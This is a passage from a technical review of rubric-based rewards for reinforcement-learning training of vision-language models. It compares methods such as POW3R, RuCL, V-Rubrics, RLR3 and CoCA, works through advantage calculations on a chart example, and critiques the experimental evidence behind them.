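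However, an all-or-nothing rubric is much stricter than a check on the final answer, and answer-only GRPO often improves models. The result is strong evidence for partial credit when a task has many requirements, but weaker evidence for it when a question has a single short answer that the model sometimes gets right.

Balancing the categories and adjusting the weights added smaller gains. On the image tasks, category balancing raised the average score by 0.8 to 0.9 points over the static sum, and POW3R added another 0.9 to 1.2. The methods ranked in the same order for all six models, and each figure is an average of three runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Models trained on the static sum scored lowest of the three methods with partial credit, even though the evaluation on image tasks used that sum as its measure. However, the judges for training and testing came from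 the same family of OpenAI models, so some of the gain may reflect biases they share.

POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. It led in 14 of the 18 comparisons on external vision-language benchmarks, often by a few tenths of a point. It also led in all nine comparisons of average rubric score or strict completion on image tasks, but in only one of the three comparisons of strict completion on HealthBench.

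Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. This comes from one model, Qwen3-VL-4B on the image tasks, with scores on a separate validation set:

| Validation score | Static | Category-balanced | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 249 steps | 166 steps | 83 steps |
| 46% | 249 steps | 332 steps | 83 steps |
| 47% | 415 steps | 415 steps | 166 steps |
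| 48% | 581 steps | 581 steps | 166 steps |
| 49% and 50% | not reached | not reached | 249 steps |

The ratios compare POW3R with the slower of the two alternatives in each row. Against the category-balanced reward alone, it reached 45% twice as fast. The cause of POW3R's lead at step 83, in the first row, is unclear. Under the stated rule, its factors are all 1 until the first pass through the data ends, so until then its reward is identical to the category-balanced one. With the batch settings Tyagi and colleagues give, 83 steps cover at most about 2,700 of the 8,000 training prompts. Either the factors changed earlier than the rule implies, or the lead has another cause, such as chance differences between runs. The final scores are better evidence for the method than the speed-up.

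### Starting with easier items

RuCL also changes weights during training, but on a schedule for the whole model instead of separately for each prompt. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro propose 20 general rubric items and tested them on 2,000 questions. They kept the six that applied to at least 99% of the questions, then split them by how often the untrained model passed them. The four easier items check, for example, whether the response recognises the relevant objects and stays on the question. The two harder ones check whether the steps are coherent and whether specific visual evidence supports the inferences.

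The answer accounts for 70% of the reward throughout, and the rubric items account for the other 30%. At first, only the easier items count toward that 30%. Once the model's average score on them has been at least 0.9 for 20 consecutive steps, weight gradually shifts to the harder items. Chen and colleagues describe this as a progression from perception to reasoning, although one of the harder items also concerns visual evidence.

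RuCL argues that rarely satisfied items give noisy training signals because their verdicts vary a lot relative to their average. But GRPO subtracts the average, so only the variation itself matters, and verdicts on an item that 10% of rollouts pass vary exactly as much as verdicts on one that 90% pass. A better argument for RuCL's schedule is that a model can't reason correctly from objects it hasn't recognised. RuCL and POW3R both give less weight to items that the model can't yet satisfy, but RuCL concentrates on well-mastered items early in training, while POW3R would reduce their weight.

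RuCL averaged 60.06% over seven benchmarks, compared with 57.13% for answer-only GRPO and 52.23% for the untrained model. Giving all six items equal weight throughout produced 57.56%, only 0.43 points above answer-only GRPO, so most of RuCL's gain would have to come from the schedule. The small gain from the items alone fits a result from *Rubrics as Rewards*, where a fixed list of general items did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

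The evidence for the schedule is not very strong. Increasing the harder items' weight linearly instead of along an S-shaped curve reduced the average to 58.41%. Requiring only 10 consecutive steps at 0.9 reduced it to 57.81%, which removes most of the gain over answer-only training. Nearly half of that gain comes from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 76.0% to 85.5%. Either the method needs careful tuning, or results vary considerably between runs.

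### When every rollout gets the answer wrong

Partial credit matters most on questions like the 36.1% of V-Rubrics examples that the fine-tuned model failed in all eight attempts. The model would still answer some of these correctly at least once in the twelve rollouts used in training. If its true success rate on a question were 5%, it would fail all eight attempts 66% of the time, and twelve new rollouts would include a correct answer 46% of the time. On many of the rest, the model would learn nothing from answer-only GRPO.

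Suppose two rollouts on the chart question resemble C and two resemble D, so all four answers are wrong. With the blended reward and no veto, they score 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, and their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With the veto, the D rollouts score 0, but the advantages are the same. Either way, the model learns to prefer the responses that read both bars correctly. Better readings should make correct answers more likely in later groups, and the answer reward can then reinforce them.

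The size of these advantages is also a weakness. GRPO compares rollouts only with others in their group, so the two that resemble C receive as large an advantage as a correct response would in a group split evenly between correct and incorrect responses. The advantage applies to the whole response, so training also reinforces the wrong division.

Partial credit can even encourage a model to stop halfway. Suppose rollout F states both bar values correctly and then ends without calculating the growth. It satisfies items worth 6 of the 10 points, so its blended reward is 0.30. In a group with three rollouts like D, its advantage would be +1.73, and training would make an unfinished response more probable.

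The penalty for a failed attempt determines whether stopping earns more reward than trying. Under the chart rubric, stopping does not earn more. C attempts the division and gets it wrong but scores 0.35, slightly more than the 0.30 F gets for stopping, because C gives its answer as a whole per cent. Suppose the rubric also had a pitfall item that cut the score to 0 for dividing by the wrong year. A failed attempt like C's would then score 0, a correct one would score 1, and stopping would still score 0.30. Stopping would earn more on average if the model expected to succeed less than 30% of the time. The veto would therefore discourage attempts on hard questions, where partial credit is most useful.

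The incentive weakens once the model sometimes succeeds. If one of twelve rollouts resembles A and the other eleven resemble F, A has an advantage of about +3.3 and each of the others about −0.3. RLR3's gate removes the incentive because F fails the essential item for the growth rate and gets no reward. But the gate also removes the credit for correct readings in groups where every answer is wrong.

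Tyagi and colleagues' strict-completion results give some evidence of how serious the problem is. If partial credit mainly taught models to satisfy the easy items and stop, average scores would rise while strict completion stayed flat or fell. On the image tasks, both rose for all three models with each of the partial-credit rewards. The only contrary result is on HealthBench, where the static sum raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 1.6 points but strict completion fell from 4.2% to 3.8%, a difference of two responses on the 500-prompt test set. None of these rewards included a veto, so the results don't test the case where the incentive to stop is strongest.

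## Assigning credit to parts of a response

A weighted sum of rubric verdicts can distinguish rollouts that would get the same outcome reward, but GRPO still turns the sum into one advantage and applies it to every token. On the chart question about revenue growth, rollout C made only one mistake, in the division, but its advantage was −0.61 with the blended reward and no veto. Training therefore discourages its two correct readings as strongly as its mistake.

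Removing the answer from the reward would make training encourage C's wrong division along with its readings. C earns 0.7 on the rubric and the group average is 0.6, so its advantage would be about +0.37. Changing the weights, as Tyagi and colleagues do in POW3R, doesn't solve this problem, because the reward is still one number for the whole response.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, measured how common such conflicts are when text-only models train on medical and scientific rubrics. They split each response's advantage into one part per rubric item. In up to 54.6% of medical responses and 50.4% of scientific ones, at least one item's part had the opposite sign to the total, so applying the total to the whole response pushed some of its content in the wrong direction.

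### How V-Rubrics divides the credit

The full version of V-Rubrics keeps the items separate and limits how far each one's credit extends. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The judge checks each item against each rollout. It returns a verdict and, where it can, the sentence in the response that supports the verdict.
2. The program standardises the scores on each item across the group, as GRPO normally does with the total reward. It does the same for the answer scores.
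3. A fuzzy match, which is a text search that tolerates small differences in wording, finds where the returned sentence ends in the response.
4. The item's standardised score counts towards the advantage of every token up to that point and no token after it. If the search finds no reliable match, the score counts for the whole response.

The advantage of token $t$ in a rollout is then

$$A_t = \alpha\,z(R_{\text{ans}}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j} \rho_j\, z(s_j)\, M_{j,t}$$

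Here $z$ is the standardisation in step 2, $R_{\text{ans}}$ is the answer score, $s_j$ is the verdict on item $j$, and $\rho_j$ is that item's share of the total positive weight. The mask $M_{j,t}$ is 1 for tokens up to the end of the matched sentence and 0 afterwards. Tian and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, as in the simpler version.

For example, suppose rollout C has four sentences: the 2023 reading, the 2024 reading, the division and the answer. The first three rubric items each have 30% of the weight, and the item requiring a whole per cent has 10%. The example leaves out the pitfall item.

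| Part of the reward | C's standardised score | Contribution | Sentences it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −1.00 | −0.50 | All four |
| 2023 reading | +0.58 | +0.09 | First |
| 2024 reading | +1.00 | +0.15 | First and second |
| Division | −1.00 | −0.15 | First to third |
| Whole per cent | +0.58 | +0.03 | All four |

Three of the four rollouts read the 2023 bar correctly, so passing that item earns C less than passing the 2024 one, which only two managed. Adding up the contributions that reach each sentence gives C's advantages, and the same calculation gives those of the other rollouts:

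| Sentence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reading | +0.92 | +0.27 | −0.38 | −0.80 |
| 2024 reading | +0.83 | +0.53 | −0.47 | −0.89 |
| Division | +0.68 | +0.68 | −0.62 | −0.74 |
| Answer | +0.53 | +0.53 | −0.47 | −0.59 |

These figures use the population standard deviation throughout, whereas Tian and colleagues use the slightly larger sample standard deviation for the answer. With theirs, C's advantages would be −0.32, −0.40, −0.55 and −0.40, and B's first advantage would be +0.20. The signs and order would stay the same.

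### Why correct readings still lose

The wrong division now has the lowest advantage of C's four sentences, which is better than giving all four −0.61. But the advantages of C's two correct readings are still negative, mainly because the answer reward subtracts 0.50 from every token of a rollout with a wrong answer. The readings receive only 0.09 and 0.15, which is too little to offset that.

Rollout B shows the same effect in reverse. It misread both bars but reached 25%, so every token starts at +0.50. For the tokens in its first misreading, the 2023 item subtracts 0.26 and the 2024 item subtracts 0.15, while the division item adds 0.15 and the whole-per-cent item adds 0.03. The total is +0.27, so training makes the false reading of 60 more probable.

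More precise locations would change this little. If each item's credit reached only its own sentence, C's advantages would be −0.41, −0.35, −0.65 and −0.47, and B's first misreading would still have an advantage of +0.24. Under the actual method, that advantage would become negative only if the answer's share of the reward fell below about 32%, compared with about 29% for the summed reward.

A veto has a larger effect. If the program sets all of B's and D's scores to 0 for violating the pitfall item and then standardises the scores, B's first sentence falls to about −0.73. So whether V-Rubrics discourages a misreading that leads to the right answer depends more on having a suitable pitfall item than on locating the sentence.

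### Why credit runs back to the start

The cut-off is justified because a language model writes from left to right, so the tokens after a statement cannot have caused it. C states that revenue in 2023 was 40 before it does the division. Crediting the division for that reading would add noise to the update but no information about whether the division was right.

Earlier tokens, by contrast, may have contributed to an error. If B had first said that each gridline was worth 15 when it was worth 10, that sentence would have caused both misreadings. Penalising only the two sentences with bar values would miss that sentence, but penalising the prefix would cover it.

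However, the prefix also includes everything else before the statement. In the table, D's correct reading of the 2023 bar has an advantage of −0.80, lower than the −0.74 for D's wrong division. The reading's advantage includes the penalties for the later misreading of the 2024 bar, the division and the decimal in the answer, and its own credit of 0.09 is too small to offset them. C's correct readings likewise each lose 0.15 for the division.

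The effect grows with the number of rubric items. An opening sentence that only states a plan to look at the chart receives credit or blame for every item that follows, while the last sentence receives little beyond the answer reward. Tian and colleagues do not rescale the weights of the items still active at each token, so updates to the start of a response tend to reflect more of the rubric than updates to the end.

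Omissions cause a different problem because they have no location in the response. If a response gives 25% without mentioning either bar, the judge has no sentence to return for the failed rubric items on reading the chart. The penalty then applies to the whole response, including a correct division. This is defensible, since the missing reading could have gone almost anywhere, but it doesn't show the model where to put it.

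Matching can also fail when a sentence does exist. The judge may paraphrase it instead of copying it. If the response states a value early and repeats it in a summary, the search may find the repetition, which extends the reading item's credit over the calculation in between. Tian and colleagues call the mask a coarse heuristic and do not report how often the search succeeds.

### How separate standardisation treats rare results

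Standardising each item separately matters even without any masking. If one of twelve rollouts passes an item, the average score is 1/12 and the standard deviation is about 0.276. The successful rollout then has a standardised score of

$$\frac{1 - 1/12}{0.276} \approx +3.32$$

and each of the others has about −0.30. If six of the twelve pass, the scores are only +1 and −1.

In a plain sum, an item has the most influence when half of the rollouts pass it and little when nearly all pass or nearly all fail. Standardising each item separately removes this difference, so an item's influence depends only on its weight, as long as some rollouts pass it and others fail. POW3R does the opposite. An item that one rollout in twelve passes would lose weight in POW3R but keep its full weight in V-Rubrics.

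Rare successes can be worth amplifying. If only one of twelve rollouts reads a crowded chart correctly, that reading is what the model most needs to learn. With 30% of the rubric's weight, the item adds 0.15 × 3.32, or about +0.50, to the successful rollout, as much as a correct answer adds when half of the group answers correctly.

Judge errors are amplified in the same way. If all twelve rollouts satisfy an item and the judge wrongly fails one, that rollout loses 0.50. In a summed reward, the same error would count only a little over half as much as a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct. With a 5% error rate and independent errors, the judge would wrongly fail at least one rollout on 46% of the items that all twelve satisfy.

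*MetaRubric* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which judges give credit for a vague statement that lacks the required information. GRPO may then give that response at least as large an advantage as one that contains the information. If the undeserved pass is the only one in the group, separate standardisation treats it as a rare success.

Separate standardisation limits the effect of a judge error when nothing else varies. In a group of twelve equally good rollouts, a single error produces an advantage of about −0.50, because the item's weight still applies, compared with −3.3 in a summed reward.

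### Evidence for normalising rewards separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea outside rubric training, standardising each reward separately when a model trains on several, such as correctness and format. Its basic example has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one rollout earns one reward and the other earns none, GRPO gives advantages of +0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better rollout earns both rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. Standardising each reward before adding them gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

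Their example does not support their further claim that the method recovers a signal when totals tie. In a group of three, two rollouts earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives no update. But under their formula, the two sets of standardised scores are opposites, so they also add up to zero for each rollout. Standardising the rewards separately breaks a tie only when they vary by different amounts, and then it favours whichever rollout has the rarer success. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, makes the more careful claim that equal totals need not lead to equal advantages.

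After adding the standardised rewards, GDPO standardises the sum again over the whole training batch, so that the advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without this step. V-Rubrics does not describe this step, but its weights add up to 1, which also limits the growth.

In the GDPO experiments, text-only models learned to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 points. In mathematics, with a second reward for staying under a length limit, GDPO's largest gain over GRPO was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and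 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mainly avoided a loss of accuracy that GRPO caused while shortening the answers.

These results support separate standardisation for two or three rewards that a program can check. V-Rubrics applies it to about seven items scored by a fallible judge, which makes amplifying a rare result riskier. The experiments also suggest that adjusting weights alone is a weak way to prioritise rewards. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving that reward only for correct answers worked better, and with GDPO it raised the model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%.

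Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would avoid the amplification, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. When Liu and colleagues removed it from ordinary GRPO, their 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to learn the required format in all five runs. Zhu and colleagues also leave it out, and their method outperformed the alternatives they tested.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution as it appears, so developers do not have to list the steps in advance. Du, Meng and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to visual mathematics in *MM-PRM*. Their problem collection, MM-K12, supplies 12% of the training examples in V-Rubrics.

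The main advantage of a process reward model over a rubric is that it could mark down errors that no rubric item covers. One that sees the image, like the perception-centred model of Min and colleagues, could penalise an invented claim such as rollout E's claim that revenue dipped in 2022.

However, such a model must learn to recognise good steps from examples. Jia and colleagues argue that its scores can become unreliable on new kinds of problem or on steps written by an unfamiliar model. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the style of the steps keeps changing as the model that writes them is trained. A rubric judge's task is easier because it only involves comparing the response with a written statement.

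The step-level version of GRPO that Shao and colleagues described has the same structure as V-Rubrics, but scores steps instead of rubric items. In both methods, a correct first step loses credit when later steps are wrong, so scoring steps does not by itself solve the problem.

### Weighting tokens by dependence on the image

Other methods measure how much each token depends on the image and give the more dependent tokens a larger share of the update, which requires neither a rubric nor a step-by-step judge. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image. If the probabilities hardly differ, the model could have predicted the token from the text alone. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) hides a random 60% of the image instead of removing all of it.

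Dependence on the image is concentrated in a small share of tokens. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) measured it for about 1.05 million reasoning tokens in answers to geometry problems, and the top 3.2% accounted for 74.1% of the total. An ordinary GRPO update gives these tokens the same advantage as the rest of the response, which is a good reason to identify them.

But a token can depend on the image and still misread it. The "60" in rollout B may depend on the image as much as the "40" in rollout A, since both come from looking at the bar. Weighting tokens by image dependence changes where the update is applied, but its sign still comes from the final answer. Under answer-only GRPO, B has an advantage of +1 and C has −1, so concentrating these on image-dependent tokens would more strongly reinforce B's misreadings and discourage C's correct readings.

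*From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recognises part of this problem, noting that measuring a token's link to the image does not settle how the link should change the update. It proposes calibrating the measure against differences in outcome. *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026) argues that training only on perception tokens or only on reasoning tokens is unbalanced, because improving one kind can damage the other. It therefore gives extra weight to both.

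In *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, a verifier can give each marked span of the reasoning a positive or negative score, between −1 and 1, for its value as evidence. The program converts these scores into weights for the tokens in each span. When no verifier scores are available, the program uses a simple rule that adds 0.20 if a span names an object and gives a box around it, 0.15 if it has a time marker, and 0.10 if it has at least four words. The rule doesn't check whether the claim is true, so the model could raise its score by adding boxes and times in the right format.

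### Marking the tokens an item concerns

Two methods for text-only models match each rubric item to a more precise part of the response than a prefix. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to predict which tokens are relevant to an item. A language model labels the training data by marking the relevant passages in example responses. Some of these responses contain one small edit that breaks a rule, which teaches the relevance model to find the exact words at fault.

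During training, each item gives every token a value, which is the token's relevance multiplied by +1 if the response passes the item or −1 if it fails. The program standardises these values over the tokens of that one response, averages them over the items, and adds half of the result to the usual advantage. If a response breaks an instruction to avoid the word "ride", the penalty falls mostly on that word and its neighbours.

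Some rubric items still can't be tied to particular tokens. If the instruction is to write everything in capitals, the relevance model marks every token. If a response leaves out a required opening word, relevance is low throughout. No token stands out in either case, so the standardisation largely cancels the relevance scores and leaves every token with roughly the ordinary advantage.

Across three models and four benchmarks of instruction following, *Rubrics to Tokens* reports average gains over the strongest response-level method of 2.5 points in prompts completed and 1.6 points in items satisfied. The relevance model added 8.5% to the GPU time. A more revealing test kept the method but changed the relevance scores:

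| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.4% | 33.0% | 61.8% |
| Equal | 83.0% | 33.0% | 74.3% |
| Relevance model | 85.2% | 34.7% | 76.8% |

On two of the three benchmarks, random weights did far more harm than the relevance model did good.

CoCA, the method of Zhu and colleagues, needs no extra model. It first calculates each rubric item's credit as the item's share of the weight times the difference between the verdict and the group's pass rate. It then runs the finished response through the model with and without the item in the prompt. CoCA places more of the item's credit where the next-token probabilities change most, on the assumption that this text concerns the item. The average credit per token stays the same. To save compute, CoCA does this only for the two items with the largest credit in each response and spreads the credit for the others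 evenly.

Rollout C illustrates ideal placement, where each item's credit falls entirely on its own sentence. If its four sentences were equally long, C would receive +0.30 and +0.60 for its readings, −0.60 for the division and +0.10 for the answer. The signs are right for the readings and the division, but these values leave out the final-answer reward. If that reward made up half of the total and applied to every token, as in V-Rubrics, the four values would become −0.10, +0.05, −0.55 and −0.20.

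Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and averaged its scores over seven benchmarks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.3% |
| Summed rubric reward, equal credit for all tokens | 60.3% |
| POW3R | 61.1% |
| CoCA, one set of token weights for all items | 61.7% |
| CoCA | 64.5% |
| CoCA, token weights in random positions | 53.1% |

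Placing credit more precisely added 4.2 points over the summed reward. Using one set of token weights for all items kept only a third of that gain, so letting different items credit different sentences matters. The same model judged responses in training and in the main evaluation, which could inflate the figures. But accuracy also rose on two multiple-choice exams, from 73.8% to 77.6% on MedQA and from 51.6% to 54.4% on GPQA-Diamond.

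CoCA uses the judge's verdict to decide whether credit is positive or negative, and uses the change in probabilities only to distribute that credit among tokens. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) uses the model's probabilities for both. It raises the advantage of tokens that become more probable when the model is given the rubric and lowers the advantage of those that become less probable. When Zhu and colleagues replaced their own measure with a similar signed one, the average fell to 54.2%, below the untrained model. This suggests a risk in the approach but doesn't test it directly, because they used the signed measure to distribute credit instead of adding it to the advantage.

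In both methods, putting credit in the wrong place worked less well than spreading it evenly. If the same holds for vision-language models, V-Rubrics is right to apply an item to the whole response when it finds no match, and a false match does more harm than a missed one. Using the prefix is a cautious compromise between targeting credit precisely and spreading it evenly. This may partly explain why the prefix and separate standardisation together added only 0.30 points over a summed rubric reward.

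## Comparing rubric rewards with answer-only training

The prefix method's 0.30-point gain is over another rubric reward. The more basic comparison is with answer-only GRPO, which needs no rubric and far fewer judge calls. Tian et al. and Yu et al. both made this comparison with Qwen3-VL models, and rubric training gave the higher average each time, by 0.5 to 1.8 points. With margins this small, it matters how closely the two runs in each comparison match.

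### V-Rubrics' results

Tian and colleagues started both runs from the same fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and used the same 50,248 examples, with 12 rollouts per prompt. One run rewarded only the answer, and the other used the full version of V-Rubrics, with separate standardisation and prefixes. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and "original" is the model before fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned | Answer-only | Rubric | Rubric minus answer-only |
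|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 86.08 | 84.79 | 86.94 | 86.51 | −0.43 |
| MMMU | 69.00 | 66.78 | 68.00 | 70.56 | +2.56 |
| MMMU-Pro | 57.75 | 54.34 | 55.72 | 58.15 | +2.43 |
| MMMU-Pro, vision | 57.69 | 53.82 | 54.34 | 56.94 | +2.60 |
| General and knowledge average | 67.63 | 64.93 | 66.25 | 68.04 | +1.79 |
| MathVista | 76.60 | 78.30 | 81.10 | 81.30 | +0.20 |
| MathVision | 56.41 | 55.46 | 56.71 | 58.88 | +2.17 |
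| MathVerse, vision only | 47.97 | 47.84 | 52.16 | 49.37 | −2.79 |
| DynaMath, worst case | 40.72 | 41.32 | 41.12 | 42.32 | +1.20 |
| WeMath | 75.81 | 77.43 | 84.86 | 86.29 | +1.43 |
| LogicVista | 62.19 | 60.63 | 60.63 | 62.42 | +1.79 |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 50.20 | 48.20 | 57.00 | 56.60 | −0.40 |
| Mathematics, chart and logic average | 58.56 | 58.45 | 61.94 | 62.45 | +0.51 |

The rubric-trained model did better on eight of the 11 scores. Answer-only training did better on MathVerse, MMBench (a test of general abilities) and the reasoning questions in CharXiv (a chart benchmark). In the first group of benchmarks, the rubric-trained model improved on the fine-tuned model by 3.11 points, while answer-only training improved on it by only 1.32. In the second group, the gains were closer, at 4.00 and 3.49 points.

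The first average depends heavily on MMMU questions. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and its vision setting puts the question inside the image, so three of the four scores are closely related. Across all 11 scores, the rubric's average advantage is 0.98 points, but it falls to 0.63 if the three MMMU scores count as one.

Some of these differences involve very few questions. MMMU's validation set has 900 questions, so the gain of 2.56 points is 23 questions. That gain would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test if fewer than about 140 questions were answered correctly by only one of the two models. The loss on MathVerse is 22 questions out of 788, so it deserves about as much weight as the gain on MMMU. The gain on LogicVista is only 8 questions out of roughly 450, which could easily be chance.

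Tian and colleagues suggest that rubrics help when a correct answer depends on several intermediate claims that are easy to get wrong. They attribute the losses to requirements that the rubrics omit or misweight, such as exact symbolic form or a dataset's own conventions. Both explanations are plausible, but they tested neither. The MathVerse result is awkward for a method meant to improve visual faithfulness, because the vision-only version presents the whole question as an image. But the vision setting of MMMU-Pro does the same, and the rubric gained 2.60 points there.

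### The ablation and the starting point

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, covers only the general and knowledge average:

| Reward | How credit reaches the response | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | One advantage for the whole response | 66.25 |
| Answer and summed rubric | One advantage for the whole response | 67.74 |
| Answer and separate rubric items | Each item credits a prefix | 68.04 |

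The summed rubric accounts for 1.49 of the 1.79 points. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining 0.30 combines the effects of separate standardisation and prefixes. The two versions also differed in the judge's output limit and the handling of failed calls, which may have affected the scores. Eleven more correct answers on MMMU would be enough to raise the average by 0.30 if the other three scores stayed the same.

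The larger gain also partly reflects recovery from fine-tuning, which had lowered the general and knowledge average from 67.63 to 64.93. Answer-only training recovered about half of that loss, while rubric training recovered all of it and added 0.41 points. On the vision setting of MMMU-Pro, the rubric-trained model remained 0.75 points below the model before fine-tuning.

The 1.79-point advantage may therefore partly reflect how well each reward restores abilities that fine-tuning had weakened. Restoring abilities is useful, but it is different from teaching the model new ones. Training both versions directly from the original model would help separate the two effects, but Tian and colleagues report no such runs. The mathematics, chart and logic scores are less affected, because fine-tuning lowered their average by only 0.11 points, but the rubric's advantage over answer-only training on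 those benchmarks was only 0.51 points.

### Differences between the two V-Rubrics runs

The answer-only run split each batch of 480 prompts into mini-batches of 96 and made one update per mini-batch. The rubric run made one update per batch of 192 prompts. One pass through the data therefore took about 523 updates in the answer-only run and 262 in the rubric run.

The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶ in both runs, so the answer-only model may have moved further from its starting point in each pass. Its updates were also noisier, because each averaged over half as many prompts. In the answer-only run, the second to fifth updates in each batch used rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. The rubric run always updated the version that had just generated the rollouts, so its probability ratio $\rho$ was 1 and the clipping in GRPO had no effect.

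These differences could favour either method. More updates might help the answer-only model learn faster or make it overfit sooner. The summed-rubric version might have helped separate the effect of the reward from that of the batch settings, but Tian and colleagues list settings only for the two main runs. If the summed version used the rubric run's settings, the 1.49-point step includes the effect of the change in batch size and the 0.30-point step does not.

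Tian and colleagues list one random seed, 42, and do not say how they chose which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) to test. Both runs saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and could last up to five passes through the data. If a step is one batch, that allows about 65 checkpoints for the rubric run and 26 for the answer-only run. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint from each run would therefore give the rubric run more chances to score well by luck.

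### RLR3 on three training sets

Yu and colleagues matched the training settings more closely. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three question collections. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. For both rewards, they used batches of 128 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and 1,000 training steps. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmark scores in mathematics, general visual questions, counting, documents and charts.

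| Training set | Questions after filtering | Answer-only | RLR3 | Gain | Scores higher | Scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL39K | 9,551 | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 | 10 | 4 |
| OpenMMR | 26,070 | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 | 12 | 2 |
| DeepVision | 55,550 | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 | 9 | 6 |

The gain was largest on OpenMMR, although the paper's text calls it the smallest. Answer-only training again produced most of the improvement over the untrained model. But RLR3 outperformed answer-only training with all three training sets, so its advantage is less likely to be due to chance than one seen in a single pair of runs.

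The choice of checkpoint weakens the evidence. Yu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and reported the one with the highest average on the same 15 benchmarks. This inflates both methods' results, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. A method that stays near its peak for longer may benefit more, because more of its checkpoints could turn out to be the best.

Suppose random fluctuations in the average are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would then score about 0.77 points above their true level on average, and the best of three about 0.42. A method that stayed at its peak for ten checkpoints would therefore appear about 0.35 points better than an equally good one that stayed there for three. This difference could account for nearly half of the 0.8-point gain on DeepVision, but it would not explain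 a gain of 1.7 points.

The rule also helps answer-only training in one way. Yu and colleagues saw more late overfitting in the answer-only runs and stopped both methods early to limit it, so a comparison at step 1,000 might have favoured RLR3 more. Choosing checkpoints on a separate set of questions would still guard against late overfitting, without using the test scores.

The two methods may also differ in how accurately they check answers. Yu and colleagues describe ordinary RLVR as extracting the answer with a fixed program, while RLR3 uses a trained model. If the trained model finds correct answers that the program misses because of unusual formatting, some of RLR3's gain comes from better answer checking rather than from rewarding intermediate facts.

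### Stability over long training

With answer-only training, scores on many benchmarks rose early and then levelled off or fell, whereas RLR3 held or extended its gains for longer. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that more detailed rewards stabilise training.

This is likely because, as more groups become all correct, answer-only updates come from fewer questions, and many of those may have ambiguous or wrong reference answers. A rubric can still produce updates from the all-correct groups.

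The amount of repetition probably matters too. At 128 prompts per step, 1,000 steps cover the filtered ViRL39K set more than 13 times, but the DeepVision set only about 2.3 times. A model that sees each question 13 times could start to memorise answers and earn the full answer-only reward without reading the image. Memorising the facts in a whole rubric should be harder. The gain was larger on ViRL39K than on DeepVision, which fits this explanation, but it was largest on OpenMMR, with about five passes.

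Yu and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty. Tian and colleagues used one, and answer-only training might be more stable under their settings. RLR3's scores also fluctuated between checkpoints and peaked at different times on different benchmarks, so no single checkpoint had all the gains. Yu and colleagues suggest merging models or training one model to imitate several checkpoints, but have not tested either.

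### An independent test with no gain

No independent replication of V-Rubrics or RLR3 seems to have appeared by early October 2026. In September, the Hugging Face page for the paper by Tian and colleagues linked to one dataset but no trained models. Without the models, other researchers would have to repeat the training to check the scores.

The closest independent test is *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026), which trained two other vision-language models, Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo 2 7B, on about 2,000 physics problems with images. One reward combined correct formatting with a judge's score for the answer. The other was a rubric that gave about half its weight to the answer and the rest to the physical principle, the unit, the reasoning and the format.

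They trained each model three times per reward and sampled five responses to every test question. A judge from a different model family, not used in training, scored all the responses. The table combines results from three physics tests and gives the standard deviation between runs after each trained model's score.

| Model | Untrained | Format and answer | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 6.6% | 20.9% ± 2.5 | 20.0% ± 2.6 |
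| Molmo 2 7B | 8.2% | 10.7% ± 2.3 | 5.8% ± 5.1 |

For Gemma 4, the two rewards produced indistinguishable results. For Molmo 2, rubric training scored lower on average than both answer-only training and no training, but its runs varied greatly. The spread is consistent with one run collapsing to zero and the other two scoring about 8.7%. If that happened, the main problem would be instability, although the two successful runs would still be below the answer-only average.

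The rubric did not improve accuracy, although its partial credit did produce updates on questions that the models usually got wrong. Correct answers were rare in the training logs, so a reward for correctness alone would have given different scores to rollouts in only 28% of Molmo 2's groups and 39% of Gemma 4's. The full rubric did so in 89% and 95%.

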